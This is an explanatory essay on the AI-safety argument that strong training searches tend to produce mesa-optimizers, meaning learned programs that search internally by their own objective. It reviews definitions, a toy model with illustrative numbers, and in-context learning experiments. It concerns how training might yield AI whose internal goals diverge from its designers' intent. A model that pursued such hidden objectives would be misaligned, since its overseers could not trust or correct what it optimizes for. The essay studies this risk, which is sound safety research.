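# The argument that strong search over programs tends to return optimizers

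## The argument and what it means by an optimizer

Most modern AI programs are found by search. Engineers choose a kind of program and a set of tasks, and an automatic process tries an enormous number of candidate programs, keeping the changes that raise the score. A well-known argument in AI safety concludes that if this process is strong enough and its tasks are varied enough, it tends to return a program that itself works by searching. When the returned program runs, it compares possible actions, plans or answers and picks one that scores well by a criterion stored inside it. The argument applies to any search over programs, including natural selection, and its usual example is humans, who are products of evolution and make plans.

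Suppose a team wants a single program that plays chess, Go, shogi and a few dozen other games, and sets up a search that scores each candidate program by its wins. One candidate is a table with a stored reply for every position. This would work for tic-tac-toe, which has a few thousand positions, but no computer could hold the table for chess. Another candidate is a bundle of rules of thumb, such as holding the centre and guarding the king, but most of what helps it at chess is useless at Go. A third candidate looks ahead. It takes the rules of the game as an input, lists the legal moves, works out the replies to each, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays the move that leads to the best of them. A good search ought to find this third program, because it is fairly short, uses the same few steps for every game on the list, and would play passably at a game the team never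 tested.

The case illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because people have mostly programmed the look-ahead by hand. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They note that in the best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time, programmers had hard-coded the tree search, and only the heuristics guiding it were learned. But they think that if anyone managed to train an ordinary network to play chess well without built-in search, the network would plausibly have had to learn something like a tree search.

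### Outer search and optimization power

The outer search is the process that selects among programs by their score. In machine learning it is usually gradient descent, which adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network in small steps that reduce its errors. Natural selection and brute-force enumeration of all possible programs are also outer searches. An outer search's program space is the set of programs it could return. For a network of fixed design, this is every possible setting of its parameters.

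The usual measure of a search's strength comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the options in the space from best to worst, count those at least as good as the one the search found, and compare that count with the size of the space:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (options in the space ÷ options at least as good as the one found)

In a space of 1,024 programs, a test that throws out the worse half leaves 512, which is one bit of optimization power. Ten halvings leave a single program, so a search that finds the best one has applied ten bits. A search that returns the fourth best has applied eight, because four programs are at least that good and 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about twenty bits. The measure needs a ranking of the options and some way of counting them. It measures only how small a target the search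 hit and leaves out how many trials the search needed, which one reader complained about in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post.

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky treats planning, a search among possible futures, and invention, a search among possible designs, as the same kind of work. The argument can therefore put the outer search and the returned program on one scale. Hubinger and colleagues reason that guaranteeing a given level of performance requires ruling out a minimum share of the possible policies, which are rules that map situations to actions. This takes a minimum number of bits, which the outer search can supply in advance by tuning the program's stored responses, or the program can supply while it runs.

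Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Its programmers built it in a single effort of optimization, but the machine had to optimize each game separately. A program that picks the best of 32 legal moves applies five bits of optimization, and it applies a similar number at its next move without anyone changing the program in between.

### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves.

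Their example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing by searching through possible caps for one that would hold. Most image classifiers are similar. Training optimized them to make few errors, but they generally do no optimizing when they label a picture.

If we identified optimizers only by whether their behaviour appears to maximize some objective, every object would qualify. For any system, even a bottle cap, one can write down an objective that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, and the system maximizes that objective.

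In the 2019 paper, the outer search is the "base optimizer" and an optimizer it produces is a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta". The term refers to the whole returned program, not to a smaller agent inside it. Mesa-optimization differs from meta-learning, in which engineers set optimization as the task, because a mesa-optimizer arises when internal search happens to help with some other task.

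The idea is older than this vocabulary. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai posted a message to the mailing list SL4 asking why human beings are not "faithful servants of our genes". Dai was asking how brains that evolution had already produced came to pursue goals other than spreading their genes, and did not argue that strong searches in general produce such things. People who cite the message as the first statement of the argument, as many do, therefore give it slightly too much credit. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Dai recalls that the message went mostly unnoticed and says that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

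According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, a page with the same title on the website Arbital probably dates from then too. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, followed it with two posts about daemons in February 2017. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because it came from discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. They also thought the framework around it could be misleading. The LessWrong entry now uses "mesa-optimization" and also lists "inner optimizer" as an earlier name.

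### Five premises

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a number of factors that make a mesa-optimizer more or less likely, and do not arrange them as a proof. Put in order, the factors give an argument of this shape:

**Premise 1.** The outer search selects strongly for performance on its tasks.

**Premise 2.** Its program space contains optimizers, including some that do the tasks well.

**Premise 3.** The tasks are too varied for a program of stored responses to do well on them.

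**Premise 4.** The outer search favours short programs, and a search procedure is short compared with a list of the responses it can generate.

**Premise 5.** Neither the computation an optimizer uses at run time nor the path the outer search must take to reach one prevents the search from returning an optimizer.

**Conclusion.** The outer search will probably return an optimizer.

Premise 2 is the closest to a mathematical claim. Any general-purpose programming language can express a tree search, so the space of all programs contains optimizers. For networks of limited size, the premise needs an example. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search into its internal computation, and experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one step to the next) learned optimization algorithms. The premise is false for some spaces. A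 table that learns the right output for each input separately will never be an optimizer, no matter how long it is trained.

Premise 4 is partly mathematical, in that a few lines of look-ahead can replace an astronomically long list of chess replies, but whether an outer search favors short programs, and how strongly, depends on the particular search. Hubinger and colleagues expect almost all outer searches to favor them to some degree, though they find it less clear how strongly realistic machine learning would select for optimizers as a result.

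The remaining premises are empirical. They concern how strongly a given search selects, how many different behaviours its tasks require, how much computation a program uses when it searches internally, and which programs lie on the path to an optimizer. There were reasons to doubt the last two from the start. Developers in 2019 used far more computation to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that under those conditions it was generally better for training to do the optimization and leave behind a network of well-tuned heuristics. Gradient descent and similar methods also move by small improvements, so they can miss an excellent program if poor ones surround it. An optimizer may be hard to reach this way because it may need much of its machinery in place before it gains any advantage.

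Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other, since a strong enough preference for short programs could favour a search procedure even where the tasks vary little. Together they rule out the giant table, but they don't rule out a compact method that solves the problem directly. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the schoolbook procedure for solving a set of linear equations, is short and works on an unlimited variety of instances without trying out any candidates. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play. The conclusion therefore requires a further premise that the tasks have no such direct method, or none that the outer search can find as easily as it finds a search procedure. This is natural to assume about chess, but much less obvious for the tasks on which people train most AI systems.

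Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies the mathematics of goal-directed systems, would call a finished version of the argument a "selection theorem". *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* explains the term as a result that lets us infer something about a system's structure from the fact that a process has selected it for certain behaviour. The field is most interested in structure that combines a model of the world, a search process and some representation of value. The five premises informally sketch such a theorem, but they still assume much of what it would have to prove.

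Arbital's *Optimization daemons* makes a more modest claim: a large amount of optimization pressure on a system *can* turn it into an optimizer. One example suffices to establish that, and Arbital offers natural selection. The 2019 version is about what tends to happen, so it needs the premises about tasks and short programs, to which nothing on the Arbital page corresponds. What the page offers instead is a list of four safety conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever an advanced AI applies optimization pressure:

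- The pressure is knowably too weak to create a daemon. Arbital judged this "seemingly true" of all systems then existing, apart from the word "knowably".
- The space being searched is not general enough to contain a daemon under any amount of pressure. Arbital's example is a three-layer network without recurrence and with fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably" never produce one.
- The AI that runs the search understands the problem well enough to avoid creating reasoning systems outside itself.
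- Any reasoning subagents that the AI creates share all of its goals and safety properties.

The first condition is that premise 1 is false, and the second is that premise 2 is false. The third requires an outer search with enough understanding to watch for the problem, which gradient descent and natural selection both lack. The fourth would make an optimizer harmless but would not stop one from appearing. So only the first two help predict whether a present-day training run will return an optimizer, and neither is easy to check. Training pressure has grown a great deal since the page appeared, and the networks now in use are far deeper than three layers.

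### Where the definition decides the answer

So far "optimizer" has meant a system that searches. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the 2019 definition, Abram Demski argues that the word covers two rather different things. A selection process can construct any option in its space, gets a score for each one it tries, and is judged only on its final choice. Training a network is like this. A control process has one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors, moves its fins and flies a single path, and every adjustment counts because it cannot go back. The missile also doesn't need a criterion written down inside it.

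Measuring optimization in bits works differently for a selection process than for a missile. A selection process has an explicit space of options. The missile's target is small only in comparison with all the paths it did not fly, and someone has to decide which of those paths to count.

Demski compares five objects. A bottle cap has no sensors and essentially no moving parts. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, and achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings without appearing to represent a goal. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it probably steers by formula (Demski says he is unsure about real missiles). A chess program controls the course of a game by searching among moves at each turn. Under the 2019 definition, only the chess program is an optimizer. Demski thinks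 that systems become "agent-like" somewhere earlier on the list, and he says that leaving out controllers such as the thermostat "isn't obviously right".

The exclusion matters especially for premise 5. A controller steers toward an outcome without internal search, so a limit on run-time computation that rules out searching programs does not rule out controllers. An outer search under that limit might return a controller quite capable of pushing the world in a particular direction, but the argument's conclusion, read strictly, would still be false because a controller does not count as an optimizer.

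In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge makes another distinction, based on when the work of optimizing is done. A direct optimizer does it when given a situation x, by computing the action a that maximizes some score U(x, a), and with more time it can search further. An amortized optimizer does the work beforehand. Training fits a function f to a large collection of situations and good answers, and the system then outputs f(x), which takes little computation. It is called "amortized", a term from statistics, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

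A direct chess program needs the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortized one would have to be trained on millions of games. Many strong systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, the Go program, the tree search uses learned estimates to choose which moves to examine first and to judge how good the positions are. A purely amortized "optimizer" in Millidge's sense does no searching when it runs, so it is not an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Millidge restates the whole argument as the question of whether amortized training tends to create a direct optimizer somewhere inside the function it fits.

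The three distinctions give different verdicts on the same systems:

| System | Explicit search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Control (Demski) | Direct or amortized (Millidge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an optimizer: it compares no options | A controller, though a weak one | Not direct; its response is a fixed rule, which a designer supplied |
| Tree-search player | An optimizer | A controller that uses selection inside | Direct, often with amortized estimates to guide it |
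| Trained policy | Not an optimizer, unless training built a search inside it | A controller, if it reacts to feedback as it goes | Amortized, with the same exception |

The trained policy is the case people want to settle, and its row is the one with the exceptions. Applying the test requires looking inside the network and deciding how much of its running to examine. Millidge points out that a network which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, with no loops, has little room for an extensive search. If the network's outputs are fed back as inputs, as they are when a language model writes out its reasoning, the search can spread over many passes. The same network could then meet the test over a whole run even if it fails on every single pass.

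Policies that adapt as they run are also hard to classify. Suppose a network is trained on thousands of rows of slot machines with unknown payouts, and its parameters are then frozen. Given a new row, it will try the machines for a while and settle on the one that pays best. This behavior looks very much like a search, but the network may only be keeping a running tally and applying a fixed rule to it. Demski classes the slot-machine problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money, so a machine can't be tested without consequences.

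Writers also disagree about what "search" means. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth, whose arguments the post disputes, replied in the comments that he means a process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, by whatever method. For him, running through candidates one at a time is only the crudest way to do that.

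Wentworth and Vendrov disagree most sharply about whether human problem-solving counts as search. Wentworth observes that people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and he thinks advanced search looks like this. Vendrov replies that someone who directly considers only a few dozen possibilities is "not very search-like". This is awkward for the argument, because humans are its main example. Wentworth's usage avoids the difficulty but is vague, and another commenter objected that it covers every way of solving a problem, including lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work only on a small number of problems. By that standard, the program that accepts the rules of any board game is clearly a search, but a tree search that can play only chess may not be. Much of the disagreement over whether gradient descent will produce search comes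 from the two sides using the word differently.

Some later work uses the term "mesa-optimization" even more broadly. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, applies it to a learned process that runs within a single pass through a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Such a process can be optimization in a valid mathematical sense without comparing actions or plans, so evidence for it is not automatically evidence for the argument's conclusion.

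An advantage of the 2019 definition is that one can, at least in principle, check whether it applies to a program by inspecting the program's internals. Its weakness is its uncertain link to the reason people cared about optimizers, which is that they might push consistently toward some outcome. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective. In a footnote they call this assumption reasonable but concede that it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". Plants are some reason to doubt that search is necessary, since they seem to push toward outcomes without it. Search may also be insufficient, because a program could search afresh at every step by a criterion that changes with the situation, and so pursue nothing in particular over time.

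They also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to say whether a given model is one. Later work has not settled the question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties with both behavioural and mechanistic definitions, and instead proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulation. Finding a search inside a trained network would therefore support the argument's conclusion but would still not show whether the network consistently pursues a goal, and a network without search might also do so.

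## Estimating the pull from varied tasks

Premise 3 is that varied tasks defeat a program of stored responses, but it leaves open how varied the tasks have to be. Hubinger and colleagues address this question in their 2019 paper with what they call a toy model, and they concede that many of its simplifying assumptions are questionable. The model is still useful because it turns the premise into an inequality with only a few quantities.

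### Why variety favours search

An outer search finishes before the program encounters a particular situation, so it must prepare the program for every situation that might come up, and effort put into the responses for one doesn't help with the others. If training uses a million steps to refine how a program responds to one chess opening, those steps don't improve its shogi. A program that looks ahead searches when the game and the position of the pieces are already available to it. It can use all its computation on that position, and then use the same amount again on the next one.

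A searching program can also work out a response to a situation that training never included as soon as it arises, whereas the outer search can only correct the program afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the contrast with plants, which have fixed responses that evolution has to keep simple, and animals with nervous systems.

### The 2019 model

The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of task instances, each of which requires a completely different policy.
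- P is the optimization power of the outer search in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization power, also in bits, that the returned program applies to each instance when it runs.
- f(x) is the number of bits the outer search must spend to get a program capable of x bits of search.

Once the outer search has paid for the searcher, it has P − f(x) bits left for tuning stored responses. No two instances share a policy, so it must divide these bits N ways. The program's own x bits all go to the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives

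(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the outer search picks the x that makes this sum largest, subject to f(x) ≤ P, since it can't spend more than it has.

A program that does no searching has x = 0 and costs nothing in this respect, so each instance gets P/N. Subtracting that from the sum above leaves a gain of x − f(x)/N, which is positive when

N > f(x)/x.

The right-hand side is the number of bits of outer search needed for each bit of search the searcher supplies. If each bit of internal search takes 300 bits of outer search, internal search is worthwhile once there are more than 300 instances. P has dropped out of the inequality, so in this model more training doesn't change how many instances are needed to justify a searcher, though it can make it possible to find one that takes many bits of outer search.

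The 2019 paper has no numerical example, so these figures are invented for illustration. Let P be 10,000 bits and let f(x) = 100x², so that each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. The best x is then N/200, up to a limit of 10, where the searcher uses the whole budget. The last two columns instead assume that it takes a fixed 5,000 bits to get a searcher that supplies 10 bits, and that fewer than 5,000 bits gives no search.

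| N | Bits per instance without search | Best x at smooth cost | Total at smooth cost | Gain | Total at fixed cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 0.25% | 60 | −40% |
| 500 | 20 | 2.5 | 21.25 | 6.25% | 20 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 25% | 15 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 12.5 | 150% |

With the smooth cost, a little search helps at every N because it uses almost none of the budget, though at N = 100 the gain is negligible. With the fixed cost, search helps only above N = 500, and below that it does real harm by using up half the budget. The fixed cost is probably more realistic for something like a tree search, which is of little use half-built.

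The answer therefore depends heavily on f, and the paper offers no way to measure f for a real training run.

### Shared structure lowers the effective N

The most doubtful assumption is that every instance needs a completely different policy. Real tasks overlap. Suppose that 1% of the tuning bits help in every instance and the other 99% help in only one. Each instance then receives the shared 1% in full, however many instances there are. Tuning works as well as it would with a smaller number of unrelated instances, an effective N of

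1 / (0.01 + 0.99/N).

For 2,000 instances this is about 95, and it never exceeds 100 even for a billion. The fixed-cost searcher in the table needed 500, so it would never be worthwhile. It could be worthwhile only if the shared part were below 0.2%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how little overlap is enough to make a fixed policy the better choice.

A reader raised a version of this problem under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog post that published this part of the 2019 paper. Developers pre-train a network on a broad range of data so that it will learn specific tasks quickly. The reader observed that the return on this shared training rises with the number of tasks, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. The reader's example was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that handled many tasks with a single policy of predicting the next word.

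Another commenter invented a game at the other extreme. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole string. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. A program can easily search all 1,024 ways the game can go from a given start, but the scrambling is designed to destroy any pattern that a rule of thumb could use. The commenter offered the game as a counterexample to a critic's claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. The critic agreed that it was an exception and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them.

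Some overlap also helps the searcher. A single look-ahead procedure works for thousands of chess positions because the rules are the same in all of them, although the best moves differ. If the rules also changed between positions in ways the program had to learn separately, it would need a new model of the game each time. The pull is therefore strongest where instances have the same mechanics but call for different responses, and weak where the responses are alike.

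N is also hard to count. Hubinger and colleagues compare an environment whose broad features stay fixed while its details are random with one that has two very different kinds of instance, where instances of the same kind are broadly alike. Which environment has the larger N depends on the level of detail used for counting. They suggest considering what happens when one level varies and the others are held constant. This lets us say that one training set is more varied than another, but it doesn't give a number to compare with f(x)/x.

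### What a bit of search is worth, and what a searcher costs

The model adds the bits from tuning to the bits from search as though they were the same thing, but tuning narrows down programs while search narrows down moves or plans. It also isn't clear how to count the bits for gradient descent. When a reader of the blog post asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space, someone proposed comparing the whole space of parameter settings with the part that reaches an equally low error, but admitted that one shouldn't really measure continuous spaces this way.

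Not every bit of search is useful, either. A program that picks moves by its own estimate optimizes for whatever the estimate measures, so if the estimate is poor, the outer search's score improves by less. If only half the program's bits counted, the searcher in the table would need 1,000 instances instead of 500. The critic in the same discussion pointed out that search generalizes well only when the program knows its options, can predict their consequences and can tell which consequences are good. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, can do all of this because its programmers supplied the rules. For the video games Dota and StarCraft, developers supplied no such simulator for looking ahead, and the critic thought training did most of the optimizing in advance.

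The model also assumes that f does not depend on N, so a searcher is equally hard to find whether it will face ten kinds of problem or ten thousand. The reason given is that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. The critic called this "blatantly false". Practical searchers carry a lot of knowledge about their domain, and without it they would repeat work that the outer search has already done. Some problems that are intractable in general also become easy when they have a particular structure, and a good searcher exploits it. For instance, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops.

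One author replied that the cost obviously depends at least partly on the environment, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need and less in how hard optimization is to get. The critic had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended there.

The disagreement affects the estimate. Suppose the searcher in the table takes 5,000 bits plus 2 bits of special knowledge for each instance. It then saves bits only above 625 instances, and above 2,500 the outer search can no longer find a searcher that covers them all. If the special knowledge takes 10 bits per instance, as many as the searcher contributes, it never saves bits.

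### Reusable subgoals

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) gives a separate argument for expecting a single general search procedure. His example is a person planning a trip to buy groceries. They look for a gap in the calendar first, because free time is scarce, and leave the choice of shop for later because there are plenty of shops. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a time late in the day. At each step the planner solves a smaller problem that comes from the larger one, rather than drawing up complete plans and throwing out the bad ones.

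These smaller problems are often the same kind of problem as the original. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one to Sacramento, and a procedure that takes any start and end point can handle both. A program that can call this procedure on its own subproblems needs only one copy of it. Wentworth adds that the shortcuts that make such a procedure fast are often general too. One common shortcut is to drop most of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. He thinks such shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal, so the program can keep them when the goal changes.

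In the toy model, subgoals increase N without increasing f. If 100 tasks each break down into ten different subproblems, the program faces 1,000 problems, but the outer search has to find the searcher only once. N increases this much only if the subproblems differ. If the same few keep coming up, the program can store their solutions, and the effective N falls again. Wentworth mentions this as a trick that speeds up search, but a program that has stored enough solutions may hardly need to search.

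In a comment on the post, Thane Ruthenis raised a point that Wentworth agreed was important and missing from it. Agents often face new situations, for which they could not have memorized a response, and when failure is fatal, this selects directly for generality. A training run creates this pressure only if it keeps presenting new situations, because an outer search cannot score a program on situations that never occur.

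Two days before the post, Vendrov had argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search. He found the point about general shortcuts strong and said the post had moved him substantially. But he thought the argument from subgoals applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly, and not to the transformers then in use. That objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning.

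Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's broad definition of search seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data. Sourbut would call the formula a very good heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals against each other. *Searching for Search*, a post from later in 2022, argues that nobody clearly understands what search is, and that the space of search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest. If Sourbut is right, Wentworth's argument still supports some general procedure, but that procedure might be a formula.

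### Experiments on task diversity

Researchers have tested something close to the toy model by training networks on different numbers of tasks. They look for in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. This is less than planning, because the networks predict a label or a number and don't compare courses of action. But the experiments are relevant to the toy model's central choice between storing an answer for each task and working one out when the task appears.

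In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so images labeled "3" in one task might be labeled "7" in the next. A plain network that saw one image at a time, with no examples, could fit only a limited number of tasks, and doubling its size roughly doubled that number. This network corresponds to the toy model's fixed policy, which has to divide its capacity among the tasks.

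A transformer that saw a series of labelled images from the same task behaved differently. With few training tasks, it memorized them, and extra examples in the prompt made no difference. With more, it used the examples to recognize which training task they came from. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough transformer began to learn tasks it had never seen. After training only on transformed digits, it classified a picture of clothing correctly about 62% of the time when given 99 labelled ones first. Kirsch and colleagues also found that the amount of memory a network could use while reading the prompt predicted this ability better than its number of parameters.

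Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, called weights. The prompt gave up to 16 inputs, each with an output equal to the weighted sum of the input's components plus noise, and the network had to predict the next output. A network that knows only its training tasks does best by averaging their lists, giving more influence to those that fit the prompt better. A network that has to handle any list does best by using ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the weights directly from the prompt.

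With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more, it moved toward ridge regression. To find where the switch happened, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training without adding tasks. More training moved the network toward its stored lists when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it moved the network toward ridge regression, even though the stored lists would have given a lower training error. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096.

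The threshold grew only roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each task, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. The range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the network did not need to be trained on anything close to a full sample of them. Weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, lowered the threshold. For small networks, greater width or depth raised it, presumably because the network had more room to memorize.

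### What sets the threshold

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such thresholds as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. One of their three settings uses urns with different mixes of coloured balls. The network sees draws from one urn and predicts the next. A memorizing predictor works out which training urn the draws probably came from, while a generalizing predictor just counts colours. They treat the trained network as a blend of the two, with weights given by

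log-odds of memorizing = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

Here t is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorizer's average training error is. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizer is, after raising both complexities to the power β. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, and fitted only α, β and γ. More urns make the memorizer's list longer and its complexity handicap greater. Early in training this handicap outweighs the memorizer's lower error and the network generalizes, but as t grows the lower error can come to outweigh the handicap. The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, including under conditions not used to fit it.

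On this account, the threshold moves with the length of training. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many urns the network drifted slowly toward memorizing, and they dispute the earlier claim that a network above the threshold only gets closer to the general solution. The question is unsettled for regression, because they report the drift in the urn setting, and Raventós and colleagues had trained small networks four times longer without seeing their threshold move. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes another set-up that allowed both kinds of solution. There, in-context learning appears and then fades with long training, giving way to a hybrid that relies on both stored knowledge and the prompt.

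The toy model cannot produce this drift, because it lets bits accumulate without limit. In practice, an instance may need only a limited number. Suppose 20 bits are enough to solve any instance. With a budget of 10,000 bits, tuning alone can solve up to 500 instances, and a searcher would add nothing. With 100,000 bits, tuning can solve up to 5,000. Once performance has a ceiling, more training raises the number of tasks needed to make a general procedure worthwhile.

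Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds in the same network. They trained it on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized them. Above that number, it first learned a general method, then memorized the chains if training went on long enough. They estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains it would never memorize them, because it would lack the capacity to store and retrieve so many tables. They extrapolated this figure from how long memorizing took as the number of chains rose.

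The lower threshold depended on how fast the network learned each method. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method without changing the network's design, the threshold about doubled. When they sped up memorizing by giving part of the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting points either found the general method soon or never found it. Near the threshold, the method that started developing first won, whereas the toy model assumes that the outer search chooses the better way to spend its budget.

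*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) comes closest to a rigorous version of the toy model. Each training document draws its words at random from one of D topics, over a vocabulary of K words. A specialized predictor has to learn every topic, which takes about D × K parameters. The in-context predictor counts the words so far and adds one to each count. A network that learns this rule from data has to estimate about K² parameters, however many topics there are. With 512 topics and 32 words, the specialized predictor takes about 16,000 parameters and the in-context predictor about 1,000. The network needs data in proportion to the number of parameters, so with many topics it learns the general rule first and specializes later. Trained transformers followed the predicted schedule, which had no fitted parameters. Given unlimited data and training, any sufficiently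 expressive network ends up specialized, since its training documents come only from those D topics.

These results also bear on whether f depends on N. Two of them support the 2019 assumption that it does not. Cagnetta and Christensen found that the data needed to learn the general rule did not depend on the number of topics, and Gibson and colleagues found that, above the lower threshold, the general method took equally long to appear however many chains there were. But Kirsch and colleagues found that more tasks lengthened the period in which training made almost no progress, and with too many tasks the network was still stuck when training ended at 50,000 steps. The general method in the first two cases is little more than counting. Learning to classify scrambled images, as Kirsch's network had to, is harder, and the difficulty of finding a planner may well grow with the number of tasks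 as it did there.

The number of tasks is also an incomplete measure of their variety. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of tasks from their spread, which it measures as an angle. A network trained on many tasks from a narrow range handled new tasks within that range but failed outside it. Networks began to generalize to the whole space only when the angle reached about 120°. This threshold stayed about the same across task dimensions and network depths. A developer could therefore add thousands of similar tasks and still get a program that works only on tasks of that sort.

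A threshold of this kind doesn't require a network that can form new features. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar progression in kernel regression, a much simpler method that predicts by comparing each new input with the training examples through a fixed measure of similarity. The method first learns the average training task, then approximates a general solution, and finally memorizes. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares this kind of learner with one that can form new features. More varied tasks narrowed the gap between old and new tasks for both, but they also made the kernel learner worse at the tasks it had trained on. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives separate memorizing and generalizing phases from equations alone.

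The successful networks in these experiments mostly learned a formula or a count. Ridge regression computes its answer without trying out candidates. The general method that Gibson and colleagues traced inside their network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. The experiments support the argument's claim that variety favours working answers out over storing them, within limits set by training time and capacity. But all of these tasks had a short direct method, and the outer search found that method rather than a program that itself searches.

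## Estimating the pull toward short programs, and the price of run time

Besides varied tasks, the argument relies on premise 4, that the outer search favours short programs and that a search procedure is short compared with the behaviour it produces. A simple proof shows that search procedures are short in this sense, at least for the crudest kind. Whether the outer search favours short programs is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

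### The brute-force bound

A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed programming language. The standard measure based on description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Lu and Oliveira (2022) explain in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*. The complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given no input. A million zeros have very low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical random string of n bits has complexity close to n because no much shorter program prints it. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

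A policy also has a description length if we take x to be the full list of its responses. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer a highly compressed version of whatever policy it ends up carrying out, since the outer search only has to encode how to look for good responses. By contrast, a classifier trained on random noise has no pattern to compress.

How short can such a program be? Suppose we have a checker V, a program that takes a candidate answer and returns yes or no. Another program can then find an answer in three steps:

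1. List all strings of bits, shortest first.
2. Run V on each string in turn.
3. Print the first string that V accepts, and stop.

The code that does the listing is the same whatever V is, so its length is a constant c. The whole program is V plus this code, and it prints the first accepted answer, x\*. Therefore

K(x\*) ≤ length of V + c.

This is a case of the general rule that an output's complexity is at most the input's complexity plus the program's, plus a constant. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) gives this rule as the classical view. Here the loop is the program and V is its input. The proof assumes that V finishes on every candidate it is run on and accepts at least one.

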